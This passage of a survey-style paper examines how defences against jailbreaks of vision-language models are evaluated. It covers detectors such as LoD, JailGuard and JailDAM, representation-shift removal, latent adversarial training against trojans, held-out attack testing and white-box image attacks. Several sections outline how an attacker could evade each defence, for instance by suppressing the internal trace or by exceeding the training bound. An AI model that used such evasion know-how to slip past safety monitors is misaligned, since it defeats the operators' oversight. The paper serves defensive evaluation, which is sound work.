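| Average AUROC, five attacks | SEED-Bench | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| | MM-Vet2 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.968 |
| Lowest AUROC, five attacks | SEED-Bench | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| | MM-Vet2 | 0.964 | 0.936 | 0.891 |
| Average δ of harmless inputs | SEED-Bench | 0.0095 | 0.0083 | 0.0024 |
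| | MM-Vet2 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate | SEED-Bench, five attacks | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| | MM-Vet2, six attacks | 48.7% | 76.4% | 71.7% |

The average AUROC falls only slightly, so LoD measures something that these attacks have in common. But the near-perfect scores depended on the choice of harmless inputs. The average δ of harmless inputs is 11 to 34 times higher on MM-Vet2 than on SEED-Bench. On all three models, the MM-Vet2 average is also above the threshold (0.075 for LLaVA) that Liang and colleagues originally set with a third harmless dataset, so an operator using that threshold would probably have seen many false alarms.

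In the revision, LoD's AUROC for MML was between 0.88 and 0.96, yet at a false positive rate of 1% it caught none of the MML attacks on any of the three models. A few harmless inputs with high scores are enough to cause this. On LLaVA, the MML attacks had δ values between 0.44 and 0.54, while the highest value for a harmless MM-Vet2 input was 0.75. In one case, a harmless request for code to reproduce a figure scored higher than an MML attack. The 1% results are based on only about 100 harmless inputs, so one or two unusual ones can change them a lot.

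In the revision, the researchers also trained the classifiers with harmful requests from HarmBench instead of AdvBench, and the average AUROC stayed at about 0.98 on every model. Quirks of AdvBench are therefore unlikely to explain the high AUROC, although the safe half of the training data still consisted of GQA questions, so the safe and harmful examples still differed in task. The researchers also measured δ for harmless questions on art, computer science and mathematics. The averages were at most 0.13, compared with at least 0.22 for every attack, which suggests that LoD doesn't simply flag whatever is unfamiliar.

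Detectors trained only on harmless data do face that risk. Hua and colleagues studied JailDAM, which applies an autoencoder to general-purpose image and text features. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71 when they added harmless questions about medical images and harmless text-only instructions to the test. The medical questions had a higher average reconstruction error than the attacks (0.166 against 0.158).

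LoD's tests still lack harmless requests in the same disguises as the attacks, such as a recipe presented as a flowchart. Without them, nobody can tell whether LoD detects the harmful intent or the disguise. Detecting either would stop the attacks in the test, but only detecting intent gives much reason to expect LoD to work against a new disguise. Dedicated detectors raised false alarms in Wang, Chen and colleagues' tests, which shows that this is a practical concern.

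Hua and colleagues offer better-controlled evidence for the hypothesis itself. They compared pairs of harmless and harmful prompts with almost identical wording, which largely rules out topic and style as explanations. The middle layers separated the two groups best. However, the prompts were undisguised, so although the experiment shows that the model represents harmfulness, it doesn't show that this representation survives an attack.

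A result on multi-turn attacks limits how far defenders can rely on the hypothesis. Hua and colleagues' detectors compare an input's middle-layer vector with those of known harmless and known harmful inputs. The detectors were only 11.2% accurate on one kind of multi-turn attack, in which each request seems innocent, when they had no training examples of it. Training on five to ten examples improved accuracy dramatically. The vectors evidently contained a usable trace of the attack, but the detectors needed examples to find it, and a defender has no examples of an attack that is still unknown.

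### Attacks fail when the input changes slightly

JailGuard (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) relies on the idea that jailbreaks are fragile. It makes several altered copies of an input and compares the model's replies. It has 18 kinds of alteration, of which 16 are random and two target the important parts of a text. The version that Hua and colleagues tested makes eight copies, usually by rotating or blurring an image or reducing its range of colours. It measures how much each pair of replies diverges and flags the input if the largest divergence is above a threshold.

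If the hypothesis is right, a future attack will also depend on precise details of the input, so it will succeed on some copies of the input and fail on others. This is plausible for attacks that consist of finely tuned pixel changes, but much less so for a request in large letters or a persuasive fictional setting. An attack that succeeds on nearly every copy would be a counterexample.

A simple calculation shows why such attacks matter. Suppose an attack succeeds on each of the eight copies independently with probability p, and JailGuard flags every input whose copies produce a mixture of harmful answers and refusals. The chance of a mixture is

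$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This is 99.2% for p = 0.5, 34% for p = 0.95 and 7.7% for p = 0.99. Under these assumptions, JailGuard is best at catching attacks that succeed about half the time and gets worse as attacks become more reliable.

Hua and colleagues found that the hypothesis often fails in practice. JailGuard's AUROC was 0.78 on LLaVA-1.6 but 0.44 on Qwen2.5-VL, slightly worse than chance. When they examined the Qwen result, they found some attack prompts that the model refused every time. Because the replies hardly differed, JailGuard did not flag these prompts, and the test counted them as misses even though no harm resulted. A fairer test would count only attacks that get a harmful reply from the model.

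Other prompts succeeded every time, so the replies were again consistent, and JailGuard treated this as a sign of safety. These misses are the real counterexamples. In another case, one reply was a plain refusal, and another began with the same refusal but then complied. JailGuard's similarity measure rated the two as close because they shared a long opening.

JailGuard also flagged harmless inputs. Rotating a photograph can change the correct answer to a question about it, which led to many false alarms on VizWiz, a set of questions about everyday photographs. In one example, the model read the characters in a blurred image differently each time, and its short replies differed enough for JailGuard to flag the input.

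Hua and colleagues warn that their settings for JailGuard may not have been the best, but Liang and colleagues independently found similar problems. JailGuard's average AUROC on LLaVA was 0.73 when the harmless inputs came from SEED-Bench, but 0.48 when they came from MM-Vet2, although the attacks were the same. Replies to harmless open-ended tasks apparently vary about as much as replies to attacks. Some attacks and some harmless inputs are therefore fragile, so a defender can't assume that fragility will distinguish the next attack from harmless inputs.

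### Images move internal states away from refusal

Guo and colleagues argue that VLMs are easy to attack because image input blurs the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) proposes a related but more specific explanation, that successful jailbreaks shift the model's internal vectors in a particular direction, away from refusal. The defence built on this idea, JRS-Rem, computes a "jailbreak direction" for each layer in advance and measures how far each new input has moved along it.

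If the shift, after normalisation, is above a threshold, JRS-Rem removes it. Let h be the vector at the last position of the input, d a vector of length one in the jailbreak direction, and s the size of the shift along d. The corrected vector is then

$$\hat{h} = h - s\,d.$$

The correction happens once, as the model begins its reply, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, which should preserve the information needed for ordinary tasks. Measuring the shift requires two extra passes over the input, which add little to the computation needed for a long reply.

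If the hypothesis is right, a new image attack will move the vectors in the same direction, and undoing the move will restore the refusal. In its evaluation, JRS-Rem defended against jailbreaks without making the model less useful. This result is a different kind of evidence from a detector's score, because JRS-Rem changes the suspected cause and the evaluation checks the effect. A detector can score well by picking up something that merely accompanies attacks, such as a style of wording.

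Three results would count against the hypothesis. Successful attacks might show no larger a shift than failed ones that use the same requests. Removing the shift from a successful attack might not restore the refusal. Or subtracting a random vector of the same length might work equally well, in which case the benefit would come from disturbing the model rather than from the jailbreak direction in particular. Researchers can run all three comparisons on attack families that were not used to compute the direction.

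Even if the hypothesis passes, it covers only part of the problem. Many attacks in the MMJailBench tests succeeded with no image at all, so a shift caused by images cannot explain their success. Removing the shift would also not restore refusals when the model never recognises the danger. This may be the case for many of the VLSBench requests, where text and image are dangerous only in combination.

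### Training against worst-case internal changes

Adversarial training means generating attacks during training and teaching the model to resist them. It often fails against attacks that differ from the ones used in training, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) observed in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They altered the model's internal vectors instead of its input. Write φ for the layers up to some chosen point and g for the remaining layers. Latent adversarial training looks for model weights that minimise

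$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert u \rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g(\varphi(x)+u),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This is the formula for adversarial risk, except that the maximum is taken over all changes u to the internal vector up to size ε, instead of over permitted versions of the input.

The hypothesis is that attacks which look completely different as inputs have similar effects inside the model. Training against the worst internal change of a given size would then protect against attacks that nobody has listed. Casper and colleagues used the method to remove trojans (hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger) without knowing the triggers. They also used it to defend against classes of attack held out of training. These experiments test the prediction directly, but not on jailbreaks of VLMs.

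A later version of the method is less general. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted extension from 2024, in which the internal changes are aimed at particular harmful behaviours. The developer has to name the behaviour to prevent, but still doesn't need to know what the attack will look like.

The hypothesis has a measurable limit, ε. A researcher can measure how far a withheld attack moves the internal vector from that of the plain request. If the attack succeeds with a move smaller than ε, the training has failed within that limit. If it succeeds only with a larger move, the training may have worked as intended, but ε was too small.

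The limit can't always be raised without causing over-refusal. In an invented example, an attack moves the vector of a harmful request by 6 units, while a similar but harmless request lies 4 units away. Training with ε = 2 doesn't cover the attack, and training with ε = 6 covers it but also teaches the model to refuse the harmless request. Images could make this conflict worse, for the same reason that Dai and colleagues' limit on unforeseen risk is too loose for VLMs.

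### What a confirmed hypothesis adds

Suppose two detectors each stop all 500 images in FigStep. Only the second detector's developers have also shown that successful attacks from several unrelated families leave the same internal trace, and that harmless inputs in the same formats don't. They therefore have a reason to expect their detector to stop any new attack that leaves this trace, whatever the attack looks like. When a new attack appears, they can quickly check whether their reasoning still applies by looking for the trace in a few examples.

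In the notation used earlier, the hypothesis is a reason to believe that the gap L_T(f) − L_S(f) is small for the attacks in T to which it applies. The defender can't infer from it what share of T those attacks make up. A refuted hypothesis is also useful. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that JailGuard will miss reliable attacks, which an average ASR would not have revealed.

A confirmed hypothesis can still fail once attackers know about it. Existing attacks may leave traces because their designers had no reason to remove them. Liang and colleagues suggest that the attacks in their tests were optimised to fool the output layer and left the intermediate layers recognisable. An attacker who knows about LoD would also try to keep δ below τ while still getting the harmful answer. LoD computes δ from the input through a series of smooth steps, so an attacker with white-box access can calculate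 how each pixel affects δ, just as for the model's output. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not cover attacks that manipulate internal representations in this way.

The other defences give an attacker similar targets. Against JailGuard, the attacker would look for inputs that succeed on every altered copy. Against JRS-Rem, they would look for an attack that stays below the threshold or moves the vectors in a different direction. Against latent adversarial training, they would look for one that moves the vectors further than ε.

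Whether a hypothesis holds against such an attacker depends on whether the model can give harmful help without the trace. Researchers could test this by erasing the trace from the model's internal vectors during a successful attack. If the model then stops giving harmful help, an attacker who suppresses the trace to avoid detection may also lose the answer. If the model still gives harmful help, the trace is only a by-product, and attackers may learn to suppress it.

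## Testing a defence on attacks withheld from its development

If a defence works for a general reason, it should also stop attacks that its developers never used. Developers can test this by withholding some known attacks from the defence's development. They first choose which attacks to withhold, then train the defence and set its threshold on everything else, and finally run the withheld attacks once.

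What a good result means depends on what the training data and the withheld data still have in common.

| Withheld | What training and test may still share | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Source, format, wording and attack method | The defence handles more inputs from the same datasets |
| A whole dataset | Attack method, sometimes the harmful requests | The defence handles other versions of attacks it was trained on |
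| A whole attack family | Harmful requests, sources of harmless data | The defence handles at least one kind of attack it was not trained on |

Several of the VLM tests described earlier use the same list of harmful requests in different disguises. A detector can then learn the requests from one disguise and recognise them in another, so a tester who withholds a family of attacks should also withhold the requests it uses.

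Developers should run the final test only once, because the best score from repeated tests is partly luck. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a detector, each of which would catch 80% of a withheld family in the long run, and tests each version on 150 attacks from that family. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will score about 86% by chance. If the developer then picks that version because of its score, the attacks have been used in development and no longer count as withheld.

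### Image classifiers and unforeseen distortions

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, applied this procedure to image classifiers. They define an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer does not know and that leaves the image's correct label unchanged. Their test suite, ImageNet-UA, reserves six attacks for testing. Two, a pixel attack and a warping attack, build on earlier work. The researchers devised the other four, which alter the image's compressed form or add fog, snow or patterned noise.

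A model's score against an attack A is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here Acc is the accuracy of model M under attack A at strength ε_k, and ATA is the best accuracy the researchers reached at that strength by training models against A. A score of 40 means that the model reached 40% of the accuracy a developer could have achieved by knowing the attack in advance.

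The table shows models trained against pixel changes with a cap on the change to each colour value.

| Cap used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against the known attack | Average score against the six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training helped against both the known attack and the withheld ones. Raising the cap from 4 to 16 improved the score against the known attack by 17 points but lowered the average score against the withheld attacks by about 5. A developer who tested only the known attack would have chosen the cap of 16, the less general defence.

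Training against pixel changes with a limit on their overall size worked better, with a withheld average of up to 50.7. Training against both kinds of pixel change took twice the computation and raised the best average only to 50.9. So adding a known attack to the training set may do little to protect against unknown ones. Even without any attacks in training, mixing simple random alterations into the training images raised a standard model's withheld average from 13.2 to 23.2, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

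Withheld attacks also have to be strong enough to expose a weakness. Kang and colleagues found that randomly generated fog and snow barely affected the classifiers, but fog and snow optimised against the model caused confident errors. One model seemed to resist warping until the researchers made the warping stronger.

The researchers acknowledge that their six attacks are not exhaustive. All six distort a picture without changing what it shows, so they are closest to the pixel attacks on VLMs. None of them resembles attacks that draw text in the image or split their intent between text and image.

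### Withholding one dataset at a time

Detectors often score almost perfectly when the test samples come from the same datasets as the training samples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much of that performance remains when the test samples come from other datasets. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text, and trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of text-only language models.

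In ordinary cross-validation, the tester splits the pooled data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUROC of 0.996. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester tests on each dataset after training on all the others, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. The chance that a randomly chosen attack scores below a randomly chosen harmless input therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

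These AUROCs pool scores from separately trained classifiers. The scores may be scaled differently, so pooling could explain part of the fall. But accuracy also fell on each of the six datasets with an official test set, by between 1.2 and 25.4 points, when the whole dataset was left out of training.

One likely reason is that a prompt's source dataset is often easy to identify. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% by guessing. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to classify the prompt. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts.

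Fomin also checked which features the classifiers relied on. For this, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal vector as a long list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. If w_j is the weight of feature j in the full classifier, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after retraining without dataset i, the stability of the feature is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

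Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.4 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. Its stability is 0.4/2.0 = 0.2, so most of its weight depends on the third dataset. A negative stability means that leaving out one of the datasets switches the feature from evidence of an attack to evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its stability is below 0.5. By that standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts, and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the share from 14% to 56%.

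The shortcuts may not cause the fall in AUROC, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Removing them on Llama changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. A stable feature isn't necessarily a sign of attack either. If it reflects a formatting quirk shared by two datasets, removing either dataset leaves the feature's weight almost unchanged.

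Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the data, also failed to close the gap. One of them removed the directions in the internal vectors that best identified the dataset, which lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too.

The same procedure works for VLMs, but the size of the gap could differ. Images give a classifier extra clues to their source, such as resolution, lettering and the style of an image generator. Many VLM datasets also contain only attacks, as FigStep does, or only harmless inputs, as ordinary sets of questions about pictures do. Before trusting a score, a tester could train a classifier to identify which dataset an input came from, using the VLM's internal vectors. If the classifier succeeds easily, the detector may be using the same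 clues.

### Withholding whole categories

Fomin also withheld entire categories of attack. Accuracy on plain harmful requests was 71.1% with one dataset withheld and fell to 44.6% with the whole category withheld. The two datasets in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, have similar internal vectors, so training on one had helped the classifier recognise the other.

In the other categories, accuracy fell by only one point on jailbreaks and by less than one on prompt injections. Accuracy on one injection dataset rose by almost 10 points when the related datasets were left out of training. A category's name is therefore a poor guide to how new its attacks are to a detector. Results also varied widely between datasets in the same category. When only the tested dataset was withheld, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench.

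### Testing the threshold as well

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it cannot show whether a single threshold would work across datasets. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. The operator of a deployed detector has to choose one threshold before the new attacks arrive.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this directly on text. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. One detector was a language model asked whether the input contained a prompt injection. Its AUROC was 0.909 on instructions hidden in documents to change the form of the output, which means that most of these attacks scored above most harmless documents. But it missed 80.5% of the attacks because they scored below the threshold.

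The threshold can also be too low for new data. Another detector in the same study flagged 1% of harmless prompts in the original dataset and 40% of harmless documents. A test on withheld attacks should therefore report detection and false positive rates at a threshold chosen before the test. If the tester adjusts the threshold after seeing the scores, the results apply to a detector that nobody could have deployed before the attacks were known.

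### Unfamiliar harmless inputs

One way to avoid depending on known attacks is to train a detector without them. Liang and colleagues did this with LoD, and *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did it with a detector that needs no access to the VLM's internal states.

JailDAM uses a list of unsafe concepts that GPT-4o generated from written content policies. CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors, measures how closely an input resembles each concept. Much like LoD, JailDAM then scores these similarities by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs. During use, JailDAM replaces the least-used concept on its list when an input resembles none of them. Its training includes no attacks, but its initial list is based on subjects the policies identify as dangerous. Success against unseen attacks on listed subjects is therefore better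 evidence that JailDAM can detect new attacks on those subjects than that it can detect attacks on unlisted ones.

Nian and colleagues report strong results for JailDAM on several VLM jailbreak benchmarks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, which also tested JailGuard, suggests that the harmless inputs made detection too easy. Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM on 80% of MM-Vet and tested it on the remaining 20% and attacks from MM-SafetyBench. They then added the medical questions and text-only instructions mentioned earlier to the test, without retraining JailDAM.

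| Measure | Familiar harmless inputs | With unfamiliar harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Precision (share of flagged inputs that are attacks) | 0.949 | 0.569 |
| Share of attacks caught | 0.976 | 0.945 |

JailDAM still caught nearly all the attacks, but it also flagged many of the new harmless inputs. This is a failure under distribution shift, meaning that the test data differed from the data the system was built on. Precision would have fallen somewhat anyway, because the second test contains more harmless inputs. The fall in AUROC is clearer evidence of the failure, because AUROC does not depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless inputs.

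Results from a much simpler detector confirm that the original kind of test was easy. Hua and colleagues scored each input by how far its internal vector in LLaVA lay from those of harmless MM-Vet inputs. With no attacks in training, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.994 on JailDAM's own evaluation setup, compared with 0.955 for JailDAM. A detector can do very well on such a test without representing harm at all, because the attacks only have to look different from one harmless dataset.

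### Comparing inputs with known attacks

Hua and colleagues' own detectors, which compare an input's middle-layer vector with those of known attacks and known harmless inputs, are meant to solve this problem. The researchers take the vector at the last position of the input and train a small network to reduce it to 256 numbers. This network keeps the datasets distinct and pushes harmless inputs and attacks apart. One of their two detectors, KCD, then computes

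$$s(x) = \lVert z - z^{\mathrm{harmless}}_{(50)} \rVert_2 - \lVert z - z^{\mathrm{attack}}_{(50)} \rVert_2,$$

where z is the reduced vector, scaled to length one, and the other two vectors are its 50th-nearest neighbours among the harmless and attack examples. The other detector, MCD, uses the distance to the nearest cluster of each kind, adjusted for how spread out the cluster is.

Suppose a medical question is 0.9 away from its 50th-nearest harmless example and 1.2 away from its 50th-nearest attack. A detector that considers only the first distance may flag the question as unusual. KCD subtracts the second distance from the first, which gives a score of −0.3. This is below a threshold of 0, so KCD doesn't flag the question. An attack with distances of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.4, and KCD flags it.

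Hua and colleagues justify the score with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. For any fixed false positive rate, the test that catches the most attacks compares how probable the input is among attacks with how probable it is among harmless inputs. The contrastive score approximates that comparison. However, the detector can estimate the probability among attacks only from attacks it has seen, so the lemma does not guarantee good performance on a new attack with a different distribution.

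The researchers' benchmark used 1,000 harmless inputs and 1,000 attacks for training. The test had another 1,000 harmless inputs, all from sources absent from training, and 900 attacks. The researchers trained on two of the three attack types in one large jailbreak collection and withheld the third, FigStep, for the test. They set the threshold using part of the training data.

The new benchmark is harder to solve by recognising the source of an input. On JailDAM's evaluation setup, a distance score based on general-purpose image and text features had an AUROC of 0.977. On the new benchmark, a linear classifier using features from the same general-purpose model reached only 0.617, even though it was trained on attacks.

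The table gives averages, over 20 training runs for KCD and MCD.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 70.6% | 27.1% | 0.789 |
| JailDAM with a contrastive score | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| KCD, LLaVA-1.6 | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| MCD, LLaVA-1.6 | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |
| KCD, Qwen2.5-VL | 96.3% | 18.7% | 0.961 |
| MCD, Qwen2.5-VL | 98.2% | 24.2% | 0.981 |

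Adding a second autoencoder, trained on attacks, made JailDAM much better at separating attacks from harmless inputs. At the chosen thresholds, the detector mainly improved by catching more attacks, while its false positive rate fell by less than three percentage points. Training on known attacks can evidently help a detector find others, but it doesn't solve the problem of false positives on unfamiliar harmless inputs.

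FigStep supplied only 150 of the 900 test attacks, so the overall figures are weaker evidence about the withheld family than they seem. On LLaVA, MCD missed about 25 attacks on average, so even if all of them were FigStep images, it caught at least about 125 of the 150, or 83%. How new FigStep was to the detector depends on whether any training images contained drawn words, as many in MM-SafetyBench do.

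The false positive rate varied with the random starting point of training. For MCD on LLaVA, it averaged 15.2% but was only 2.8% in the best run, so a single run could have been misleading. Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to training a network of about a million parameters on only 2,000 samples. They also found that grouping the training data differently would have improved MCD's test results, but they kept the original grouping because choosing by test results would have leaked information from the test.

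### How many flagged inputs are attacks?

Nearly half the inputs in this benchmark are attacks. In most deployed services, attacks are probably much rarer, which changes what an alarm means. If a share π of inputs are attacks, and the detector catches a share d of them and flags a share f of harmless inputs, its precision is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}.$$

On LLaVA, MCD has d = 97.2% and f = 15.2%. If one input in 100 is an attack, then among 10,000 inputs it would flag about 97 of the 100 attacks and about 1,505 of the 9,900 harmless inputs. Only 97 of the 1,602 flagged inputs, or about 6%, would be attacks. In the benchmark, the same rates give a precision of 85%.

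Hua and colleagues point out that an operator can choose a stricter threshold to keep the false positive rate below 1%. At 1%, precision would be about 50% if the detector still caught 97.2% of attacks, but a stricter threshold will usually catch fewer. The operator also needs harmless data that resemble real traffic to set the threshold, since one that gives a 1% false positive rate on one dataset can give 40% on another.

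Whether a precision of 6% is acceptable depends on what the service does after an alarm. If it runs a slower second check, 1,500 unnecessary checks per 10,000 inputs may be acceptable. If it refuses the flagged request, about one in seven legitimate requests fails.

### An attack that resembles harmless conversation

The multi-turn attacks that Hua and colleagues' detectors mostly missed come from SafeMTData, a dataset in which the harmful aim emerges gradually. The researchers varied the number of these attacks in the training data from 0 to 50 and always tested on the same 100, running each setting five times.

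Accuracy on these attacks rose sharply from 11.2% with no examples and levelled off at between 5 and 15 examples, while performance on the original datasets remained good. The researchers explain this with an approximate bound on the number of examples needed from each group of similar attacks:

$$n \ge C\,\frac{r+1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

Here r is roughly the number of independent ways in which the attack's vectors vary, ε is the allowed error in the score, K is the number of groups, δ is the allowed chance of failure and C is an unknown constant. For r = 2, ε = 0.5, K = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 44C. The observed 5 to 15 examples fit if C is between about 0.1 and 0.3. Because the researchers estimated C from the results, the bound could not have predicted the number of examples. But it could help explain why a few examples may be enough when an attack's internal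 vectors vary in only a few ways.

The relevant figure for early validation is 11.2%, since the improvement matters for updating a detector once a new attack is known. A tester who had withheld only FigStep would have seen at least 83% detection with MCD and might have concluded that the method generalises to new attacks. FigStep hides an openly harmful request in a picture, whereas these multi-turn attacks resemble harmless conversation, and the detectors had not learned to tell the two apart.

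### Withheld attacks are still published attacks

Every attack in these tests has already been published, so developers may still know about an attack that was withheld from the training data. They may have chosen a design because they had read about FigStep, and the underlying VLM's safety training may have included similar images. Kang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by devising four new attacks for their test, but later developers can read about those too.

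Withholding attack families more distant from those in training partly fixes this weakness, because the defence is then less able to pass by recognising formats, requests and tricks that related attacks share. In Fomin's test, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, a fall that would have stayed hidden if AdvBench had remained in training while HarmBench was withheld. The tester should choose families that work in different ways, and check with internal vectors that the defence's training data do not contain attacks closely related to the withheld ones.

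A tester can measure distance only between attacks that already exist, so withholding more distant attacks cannot make the known families representative of future ones. The withheld attacks in these studies were also not designed to defeat the defence being tested. Fomin warns that a detector with a small gap in leave-one-dataset-out testing may still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts to it.

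A failure is therefore more conclusive than a pass. If a withheld attack family defeats the defence on 30% of requests, the risk is at least 30% under every threat model that permits that family, because L_T(f) ≥ L_S(f), but a pass sets no upper limit on the risk.

Passing on several families is better evidence, but the number of families matters more than the number of inputs. Suppose a defence passes on six withheld families with 1,000 attacks each. Even if the six were a random sample of all families, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the defence fails on less than 39% of families. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 families without a failure, and Jia and colleagues' toolbox contains 13 attacks. Attackers will also look for families on which the defence fails, so future attacks will not be a random sample.

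## Using strong image attacks as stand-ins for future ones

Tests on withheld attacks depend on which attacks researchers have already published. A tester can instead attack the defence with more access than a future attacker is likely to have, without predicting what future attacks will look like. The result serves as a pessimistic estimate of what that attacker will achieve. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry.

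Images suit this approach because a tester who has the model's weights can optimise pixel values directly, which is much harder with words. Suppose that the tester and a future attacker may make the same changes N(x) and have the same computing budget, but only the tester has the weights. The tester could ignore the weights and do whatever the attacker does. If B is the success rate of the best black-box attack and W that of the best white-box attack, then

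$$B \le W \le L_N(f).$$

In practice, the tester runs one white-box attack, whose success rate Ŵ may be well below W. Ŵ is a pessimistic estimate only if the attack is strong enough that Ŵ is at least B, and Ŵ does not cover attacks outside N(x).

### Text attacks that missed known solutions

In 2023, automated text attacks were not strong enough to stand in for future attacks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues ran two of them, ARCA and GBDA, on text-only chatbots in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). Each attack could change up to 30 tokens and succeeded if the chatbot produced a chosen toxic phrase. The best success rate was 61% on LLaMA, which had no safety training, but only 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with safety training.

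To find out whether the safety training had worked or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases that were certain to have a solution. They searched by brute force for short texts that made the small, older model GPT-2 produce a very unlikely word, then ran the two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on the same cases. ARCA found a solution in 11.1% of them and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to change, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. The words were harmless, and brute force took too much computation to use on larger models. But GPT-2 is easier to attack than a safety-trained chatbot, so attacks that fail on it are unlikely to do better on the chatbot.

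The researchers then attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 through the image, with white-box access and no effective cap on the pixel changes, and obtained the toxic phrases every time. MiniGPT-4 uses Vicuna as its language model without changing its weights, so a loss of safety training cannot explain the difference from the text results. LLaVA was the most fragile, with an average change of size 0.86, compared with between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others.

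From these results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also break safety-trained text models. Zou and colleagues confirmed this later in 2023, when they used open models to build text attacks that also worked on commercial ones, including ChatGPT and Claude (recounted in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). Although this is only one case, the image attacks served well as stand-ins because they revealed a weakness that the text attacks available at the time could not.

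### What a failed attack is worth

How much a failed attack should reassure a developer depends on how often the attack would have succeeded against a vulnerable defence. Call that probability s, and let q be the developer's estimate, before the test, that the defence is vulnerable. After the attack fails, the probability that the defence is vulnerable is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)}.$$

Suppose q is 90%. A failed attack lowers q only to 88.9% if s is 11.1%, ARCA's success rate on the test cases, but to 8.3% if s is 99%. Repeating a weak attack adds little, because it will probably fail for the same reason each time.

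Developers have often overestimated s. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences against adversarial inputs. White-box access alone does not prevent this mistake. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes models that are "obscured" to an attack, meaning that the attack fails although others would succeed. The researchers reduced the accuracy of several recent defences to nearly zero with attacks that do not calculate how each pixel affects the output. A defence that merely makes this calculation uninformative can therefore stop a standard white-box attack but fail against an attacker with less access. A tester can guard against this by including attacks that do not use the calculation, and by checking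 that every attack breaks the undefended model.

Black-box tests can also miss rare failures. If a defence fails on one input in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no failure. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing each query based on earlier answers does not remove this limitation in the setting it studies, where a hidden condition triggers the failure. Access to the model's internal states can remove it, which is another reason to give the tester more access than the attacker.

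### Checking that the estimate is pessimistic

Che and colleagues tested the general idea on text models. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, producing 65 versions of the model. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks through the input and six that altered the model's weights or internal vectors. The input attacks stood in for unforeseen attacks because the researchers had not used them to develop the defences.

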